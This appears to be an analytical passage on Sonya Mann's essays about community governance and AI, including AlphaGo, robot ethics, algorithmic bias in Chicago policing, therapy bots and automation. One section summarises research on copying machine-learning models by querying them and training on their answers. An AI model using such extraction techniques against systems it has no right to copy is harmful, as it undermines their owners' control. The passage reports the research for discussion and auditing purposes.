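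Her main example is Curtis Yarvin, a computer scientist who applies to speak at a technical conference. The reviewers accept his talk without knowing who submitted it. After the announcement, the organizers learn that he also blogs as Mencius Moldbug, and that much of the wider community finds his views there abhorrent. Organizers who take the content approach cut ties with him because they consider him or his work harmful. Those who take the process approach answer that his talk was accepted on merit, and that they will remove him only through the procedure in their existing code of conduct. Both groups have the same facts but differ over whether a speaker's opinions outside the conference are the organizers' business.

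Mann used the distinction to defend each side against the charge of hypocrisy. Some feminists will tolerate the phrase "men are trash" but not "women are trash". Critics hear this as "it's okay when we do it", but Mann said they miss the rest of the sentence, "because our ends are just". People who never promised to treat both phrases alike are not hypocrites for treating them differently. Free-speech activists who defend both misogynists and misandrists are also consistent, since they want to protect the right to speak. She thought each camp kept mistaking the other's principle for malice.

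Alastair Roberts, a commenter, was less charitable. He observed that the defenders of free speech tend to be whoever is weakest at the time, and that many of them turn out to be content people "masquerading as process people" once they have the advantage. Mann called this interesting and suggested that self-interest might be the underlying principle, taking different forms in different situations. She seems not to have noticed how much she was conceding. A person who demands equal rules while weak and drops them when strong is a hypocrite in the ordinary sense, so her defense covers only people who would keep to their approach even when it put them at a disadvantage.

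Her own essay contains similar evidence, since she observes that groups often give their members due process and dismiss outsiders for what they are. The Amish, for example, follow a confession of faith that requires them to shun an offender in moderation, as a brother they hope to bring back. If one community can use both approaches, depending on whether the offender is a member, the two are less like rival camps than she suggests elsewhere.

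Eugine Nier pointed out that a process group, which admits anyone who follows the procedure, must also admit people who don't believe in procedure. Once inside, they can ignore it and bring in others who share their views. A content group can avoid this by refusing to admit them. Mann answered "YES" and said she knew of only a few groups that guarded against this problem successfully. Process communities may therefore need to make some judgments about people's beliefs to survive, even though they exist to avoid doing so.

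The longest reply, Status 451's *The Backchannel is the Message* (2017), appeared two days after the essay. In it, a blogger signing as samuelthefifth liked the model but said it did not match practice. The blogger argued that the social justice side, supposedly indifferent to process, had spent years getting software projects and conferences to adopt long codes of conduct. These codes list forbidden behavior in detail and then end with a clause covering anything else the organizers consider inappropriate. The blogger also claimed that activists broke their own rules when they had a target, citing a recent dispute in the Drupal software community in which a committee found no violation by the accused man but passed the case upward anyway. The piece is openly hostile and tells the Drupal story from one side, but it does quote a real catch-all clause, which lets maintainers ban people for any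 behavior "they deem inappropriate, threatening, offensive, or harmful".

Such a clause is a problem for the Yarvin example, because a promise to remove him only under the code of conduct means very little if the code lets organizers remove anyone. Mann linked to the reply, calling it "great", and didn't try to rebut it.

The distinction can be defended using a comment Rao made a few days later. Rao said that content, in Mann's sense, is mainly about making processes serve judgments instead of replacing them, and gave redlining as an example of an orderly system that denied housing to black people. On this reading, a community's approach depends on whether the rules or the leaders' judgment prevails when somebody the leaders want gone is cleared under the rules, however many rules the community has written. If samuelthefifth's account is accurate, the Drupal leadership put its judgment above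 the rules, and Mann's model fits the case after all.

Mann also denied that either approach makes people free. Someone living alone can do anything their surroundings and abilities allow. A second person brings the problem of how to get along, and a third makes factions possible. A community that adopts rules has already decided to limit its members and only has to choose how. Content people push out those who don't share the majority's beliefs, while process people make everyone obey the same rules. Mann thought most people accept some constraint in exchange for company and the benefits of cooperation.

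Roberts replied, citing Edmund Burke, that restraints can make people freer by letting them do things they couldn't otherwise do. A moderator who silences a heckler limits one person but allows another to finish speaking. Mann's conclusion holds only if freedom means the absence of constraint, and on that definition it is true of any government, so it is no reason to prefer either content or process. Mann herself had once taken the content side and had since moved to process. Seeing the structure of both positions had made her less attached to either, but she still tended to defend process by default.

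## Writing on artificial intelligence

Mann began writing about artificial intelligence before she knew how it worked. In a dispatch from around the end of February 2016, she told readers she was spending the evening reading about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. "I don't understand the concrete mechanisms by which computers do intelligence-y things," she wrote. She knew some of the keywords and had a general idea of how they fitted together. She also couldn't write code or build a database, and thought she was useful to the technology industry because she could communicate and handle people.

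By then she had been covering the subject for about two months, mostly through Twitter bots, small programs that post automatically. Her interview with Derek Arnold about his security-camera bot led her to Beau Gunderson, a bot-maker who also became a backer of Exolymph. One of Gunderson's bots paired a line from the news with a rhyming line of hip-hop. When the subjects happened to match, the pairing seemed deliberate, but Gunderson put this down to luck. He told Mann he was no expert on AI and didn't think it threatened humanity. He also warned that people who write algorithms build their own assumptions into them, a point Mann later took up.

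Mann made some of her first predictions about AI in "You Can't Imagine Mechanized Genius", from around the start of 2016. She wrote that machines might learn to imitate human manners but would never think like people, and that their creativity would seem foreign once they became sentient. She rejected the argument that a computer can't be creative because people programmed it, since people have biological presets too. Her claim that logic constrains computers fits programs with handwritten rules better than it fits machine learning, which relies on statistical patterns.

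A few months later, around May, Mann gave a more accurate account. She explained that computers, unlike the brain, identify pictures through layers of mathematical analysis that learn to recognize patterns of pixels. Changes that look silly to a person can fool them.

In "Software Is Hungry", Mann welcomed the news that AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo had won two of the five games when she wrote it, so it dates from around 10 March 2016. She was glad that AI was advancing so fast, "despite the accompanying proliferation of media fear-mongering", and thought the programmers and data scientists deserved recognition. She also thought the outcome of the match was already clear. Lee won only the fourth game, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

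The rest of the dispatch is about passwords. Mann had reset her laptop and was logging back in to websites, and it disturbed her how many companies kept data about her. She connected this to AlphaGo by saying that software was taking over everything, and that she was okay with it. The connection is loose, since a program can play Go without holding anyone's personal data.

### Robots and their owners

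In one of the first issues of Exolymph, from about December 2015, Mann told a story about Eliza, a robot courtesan who imitates human signs of stress so that customers will feel sympathy and do less damage, which saves the manufacturer money on warranties. The narrator insists that Eliza doesn't think, and that a man who cut off her head would wrong only the corporation.

Around June 2016, Mann made the same case in an essay for Exolymph. She argued that if a robot is conscious, abusing it is as wrong as abusing a person. If it isn't, the abuse doesn't hurt the robot, but it could still be wrong because of its effect on people. Someone who gets used to treating a woman-shaped machine violently might start to treat women that way. Mann noted that researchers had reached no consensus on whether pornography or video games have such effects, and left the question open. She didn't say how anyone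 would find out whether a robot was conscious. Her own story shows the difficulty, because the manufacturer designed Eliza to behave as if she were suffering.

In two other stories, people use machines to do harm. In "Whence Came the Intruder?", from spring 2016, an engineer dies inside a house-sized computer that isn't sentient, and the cause turns out to be sabotage. In "Unconvincing Androids", from about late summer, a series of impersonations and an abduction lead to a law requiring androids to have visibly hollow heads. The androids did these things because their owners "programmed them for nefarious purposes", not because they had rebelled. The law makes it harder to pass a machine off as a person, though Russian factories still make convincing androids.

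### "Means & Ends of AI"

Mann directly addressed who controls a machine's goals in "Means & Ends of AI", from around May 2016. She started from a long essay by Adam Elkus, who described researchers' hope that a machine could learn values by interacting with its surroundings. Elkus noted that someone would still have to steer the machine toward the "correct" lessons. He also argued that any engineered system is a product of the society around it.

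Mann agreed that computers and software are tools people build for human purposes. She was most interested in the possibility that machines might go beyond those purposes, but she knew that some people dismissed this as unrealistic. She therefore asked questions that apply either way: whether people can properly encode "human purposes" at all, who gets to define them, and whether anyone can adjust them later. She thought adjustment would be harder with a machine that learns from its own past, because its owners can't easily start over.

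Mann drew on Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, to address who defines the purposes AI serves. Harris argued that technology companies give people an illusion of free choice, since the companies set the options and profit whichever one people pick. Mann thought the same was true of AI. A company chooses how its software analyzes data and what result it aims for, such as turning more visitors into buyers, and users can't ask for a different aim. She wondered what would happen if companies stopped treating their business goals as human purposes.

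In her last paragraph she gave up on the idea, writing that it would never happen and that Harris's proposed "FDA for Tech", modeled on the US agency that approves medicines, was "ludicrous". She added that the needs of platforms and users "align well enough to create tremendous economic value", and that this was probably the best the system could do.

This doesn't answer her question of whether business goals are a fair substitute for human purposes, because economic value is too close to a business goal to settle it. Harris's complaint was that a product can make a lot of money while working against what its users would want if they thought about it. Mann can't cite people's continued use of the platforms as evidence either, because on Harris's account the menu of options has shaped that choice. Competition would help if users could leave for a company with different aims, but a few months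 later, at Ribbonfarm, she argued that the internet tends to give one winner most of the market. She also dropped her question about adjusting the goals later. That question matters even if the fit between users and companies is good enough now, because someone would have to be able to improve it when it gets worse.

Mann may well have been right that companies wouldn't change their aims voluntarily. But she called the idea of regulation ludicrous without arguing against it, so she didn't show that users could expect nothing better.

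She had been less accommodating a few issues earlier, in "Foozles + Whizgigs + Dopamine". She quoted the writer Kate Losse, who said that no choice in building an algorithm is neutral, because it reflects what the maker values most. Mann applied this to people, who also adjust their behavior to whatever brings rewards. She ended with a satirical description of a job that requires access to the worker's brain, so that managers can administer fear or pleasure at will.

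In both pieces she used the term "unsupervised machine learning" too loosely. Unsupervised software looks for structure in unlabeled data and gets no rewards. In "Foozles" she described learning by trial and reward, which is called reinforcement learning and is also closer to what Elkus had in mind. The mistake weakens her argument little, because someone has to decide what a reinforcement learner gets rewarded for, and that decision is an obvious place for a company to put its own goals.

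### Copying a model and auditing an algorithm

Mann's "You Wouldn't Steal an Algorithm!", from early October 2016, is about a technique that weakened companies' control over their software. Computer scientists at Cornell Tech, the Swiss institute EPFL and the University of North Carolina had described it in a paper, which the journalist Andy Greenberg had reported on. They copied machine-learning models without seeing inside them, by sending a model queries, collecting its answers and training their own model on the results. After a few thousand queries, or sometimes only hundreds, the copy could predict the original's answers with nearly 100% accuracy.

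In Exolymph, Mann called the researchers' approach "genius". They had used machine learning, which is good at finding patterns, to copy another machine-learning program from its output. She cautioned that more complex models with more opaque results would be harder to copy.

Mann looked forward to lawsuits, apparently for the entertainment, and to mudslinging on Twitter. One such dispute came in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models.

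Mann more seriously suggested that journalists could use the technique to expose how influential algorithms work. A copy gives the same answers as the original without explaining them, but a reporter could run it thousands of times, changing one detail about an imaginary applicant each time, to see which details altered the result. The reporter would first need to query the original, which the organizations with the most to hide are least likely to allow.

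Mann had recently written about an algorithm that deserved this kind of scrutiny, Chicago's "Strategic Subjects List". Chicago's police department and the Illinois Institute of Technology had built it to rank the people most likely to commit or suffer gun violence, using data such as earlier drug arrests, gang affiliation and age at the latest arrest. It first identified 426 people, whom the police said they had targeted with preventative social services. A study by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, found that the list hadn't helped the police keep these people away from violent crime. It also found that they were no more likely to receive services, but were arrested more often.

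Mann was furious. She thought software working from arrests and gang labels would reproduce the effects of slavery and racist policing, only more efficiently than a person could. She wondered what proportion of the people on the list were black but had no figure. Her suspicion was still reasonable, because an arrest record reflects where the police have been looking as well as what someone has done. If being on the list leads to more arrests, a program that counts arrests may also count the ones it helped cause as new evidence.

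Mann later interviewed the software engineer Bob Poekert, whom she followed on Twitter and admired for his contrarian remarks. She quoted his remark that the kind of machine learning that people can sensibly call biased is "rebranded actuarial science", the mathematics insurers use to estimate risk. On the phone he told her that people had been labelling projects "AI" to attract funding since the 1980s. Mann replied in her write-up that the meaning of the term had changed a great deal, and that automated decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, used to count as AI. Poekert's comparison fits the Chicago list well. It suggests that the problem is an old one, but the problem is no less serious for that, since police may make an arrest based on a risk estimate, while an insurer uses one to set a price.

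### Therapy bots

Mann was more hopeful about software for mental health. In "Therapy Bots and Nondisclosure Agreements", from about late summer 2016, she wrote that effective therapy bots would be a "miracle", stressing the word "effective". She didn't expect them to be better than human therapists, but they would be far cheaper, so people who had never had access to professional care might get some. Rich people would still have better care, but she thought being poor with a smartphone while the rich have laptops was preferable to living in a world without computers.

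Mann worried about the records of therapy sessions with bots. A bot's owner would keep the data on its servers, and she asked whether the confidentiality rules for human therapists would apply, along with privacy laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical information in the United States. She said she would not let even a therapist she trusted record their conversations, because companies of all kinds suffer data breaches.

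She then gave an example that she guaranteed would happen. An abusive employee of a therapy-bot company opens the session data of his or her spouse, who uses the service. Mann asked what would happen next and who would be responsible. This requires no outside hacker, and the company may have done nothing worse than give an employee too much access. Technical limits on access matter more to the spouse than legal responsibility, because any penalty would come after the abuser had read everything.

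Mann said that people already had a hard enough time protecting sensitive data, but she did not say that such harm would outweigh the benefits. She also assumed the bots would be effective, so she did not address the damage a bot could do with bad advice, even if the company stored the conversation safely.

### Automation and jobs

In "Career X-Risk", probably from early 2016, Mann told Exolymph readers that AI was starting to scare her more and more, but that she was still "skeptical of x-risk" (existential risk, usually meaning a threat to humanity's survival). She gave no reasons for her skepticism. She worried about becoming obsolete. She expected full automation of her work to take a long time, but thought that before then, people who understood computers better might connect several programs and do her job with less human labor.

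Mann's early dispatches on automation and employment draw mostly on other people's arguments. The economist James Bessen argued that automation would create more jobs than it destroyed because it lowers prices, which attracts customers. Mann found this somewhat convincing. She also quoted the writer Daniel Akst, who thought technology had reshaped employment into an hourglass, with more jobs in finance and food service and fewer in between. She agreed that efficiency makes societies richer, but pointed out that artisans had lost their livelihoods during the Industrial Revolution.

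The programmer Steve Klabnik, who wrote documentation for the Rust programming language, gave Mann a more detailed account in an email interview, probably from around spring 2016. He asked her to imagine a weaver who makes ten yards of cloth in a ten-hour day and earns a dollar. The factory owner installs a better loom, and the weaver now makes twenty yards for the same dollar. The labor cost per yard falls from ten cents to five, and the owner keeps the difference. Other factories then buy the same loom and undercut one another until the price of cloth halves. The weaver benefits only then, as a customer, and by that time the owner may be installing the next loom.

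Klabnik backed this up with US figures for 1973 to 2013, when productivity rose by 74% and a typical worker's hourly compensation by 9%. He said that under capitalism the role of technologists like himself is to automate people out of jobs, and that they should take this more seriously. He wanted society to keep the machines and spend the gains on people, perhaps through retraining or more leisure.

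Nobody in Klabnik's example loses a job, and Bessen's argument helps show when someone would. If halving the price makes customers buy more than twice as much cloth, the factories need more weavers, but if customers buy less than that, some weavers lose their jobs. Bessen's optimism therefore depends on how much more of a product people buy when a machine makes it cheaper.

Mann also wrote about basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. She quoted Jon Stokes, a founder of the website Ars Technica, who thought technology people expected companies that automate to win the market, governments to tax their profits, and the money to go to the workers those companies laid off. Roy Murdock replied that companies which win by cutting every cost would also cut their taxes, by moving money offshore and lobbying for loopholes. Mann thought the question of funding was fair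 but had no answer.

In a story from around May 2016, Mann imagined people renting out their bodies for manual labor because robots lack human sensory intuition. The people stay unconscious while they work. The following month she discussed another writer's idea that digital copies of people might have to work to pay for their own deletion. Mann objected that anyone able to upload a person could surely write software to do the work, unless intellectual property rules made AI more expensive than people.

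Around the same time, Mann guessed that society would adjust to automation as it had after the Industrial Revolution, with a very painful transition. She credited the theory to Ben Thompson. By March or April 2017 she was less comfortable with the comparison, and she sarcastically titled a dispatch "Yup, Everything Will Definitely Be Fine Since No One Will Lose Their Job Ever".

The piece starts from a comment by AlisdairO, a user of the forum Hacker News, who argued that many people can't move into highly skilled work, and that unskilled jobs also give displaced workers somewhere to go while they retrain or wait for retirement. Mann put the first point more harshly, saying that the average person is not very smart. She described a hypothetical "Joe Schmo" who can handle routine paperwork but can't analyze information. She said that automation was taking over the paperwork and that, as far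 as she knew, nothing could make him more intelligent. She insisted that this didn't make him a bad person, and that she was not in favor of eugenics.

Her evidence was thin. She quoted a joke by the comedian George Carlin and asked readers to remember high school, but didn't estimate how many workers can't retrain. She also quoted the Harvard economist George Borjas, who said that IQ and economic outcomes are only weakly related and that persistence and motivation matter too. If Borjas is right, an intelligence test won't identify who can learn a new job. Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, shares her concern that there may be plenty of work that people can't do, but gives more reasons for it. Some people lack the skills, some live in the wrong place, and some have an identity at odds with the work on offer. Better training could help with the first problem and moving with the second,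 so the outlook is less fixed than for Joe Schmo.

Mann then discussed two common replies to fears of mass unemployment. She quoted the journalist Josh Barro's objection that basic income replaces wages but not the sense of having earned them by doing something useful. Barro added that robots had not taken the jobs yet, which also counts against the urgency of Mann's warning. Klabnik's proposal partly avoids the objection to basic income, since shorter hours or retraining would leave people with work to do.

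Mann argued against comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution by quoting Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could already, or would very soon, automate almost anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thought. Mann acknowledged that this was far from all work, but noted that many jobs consist of one-second tasks strung together. Ng's limit is now badly out of date, since AI handles financial analysis and legal review, according to a commentary from the Thomson Reuters Foundation. This strengthens Mann's case that AI differs from earlier machines, but undermines her distinction between Joe Schmo and the "competent knowledge workers" she was addressing. She had been more accurate earlier, in "Career X-Risk", where she worried about her own job.

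Mann set aside general AI (a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking) as something "I don't want to get into here". She forecast "a difficult couple of decades", because most hard problems can't be solved quickly. She gave no figures for unemployment or wages, so her forecast is consistent with either mild or severe disruption.
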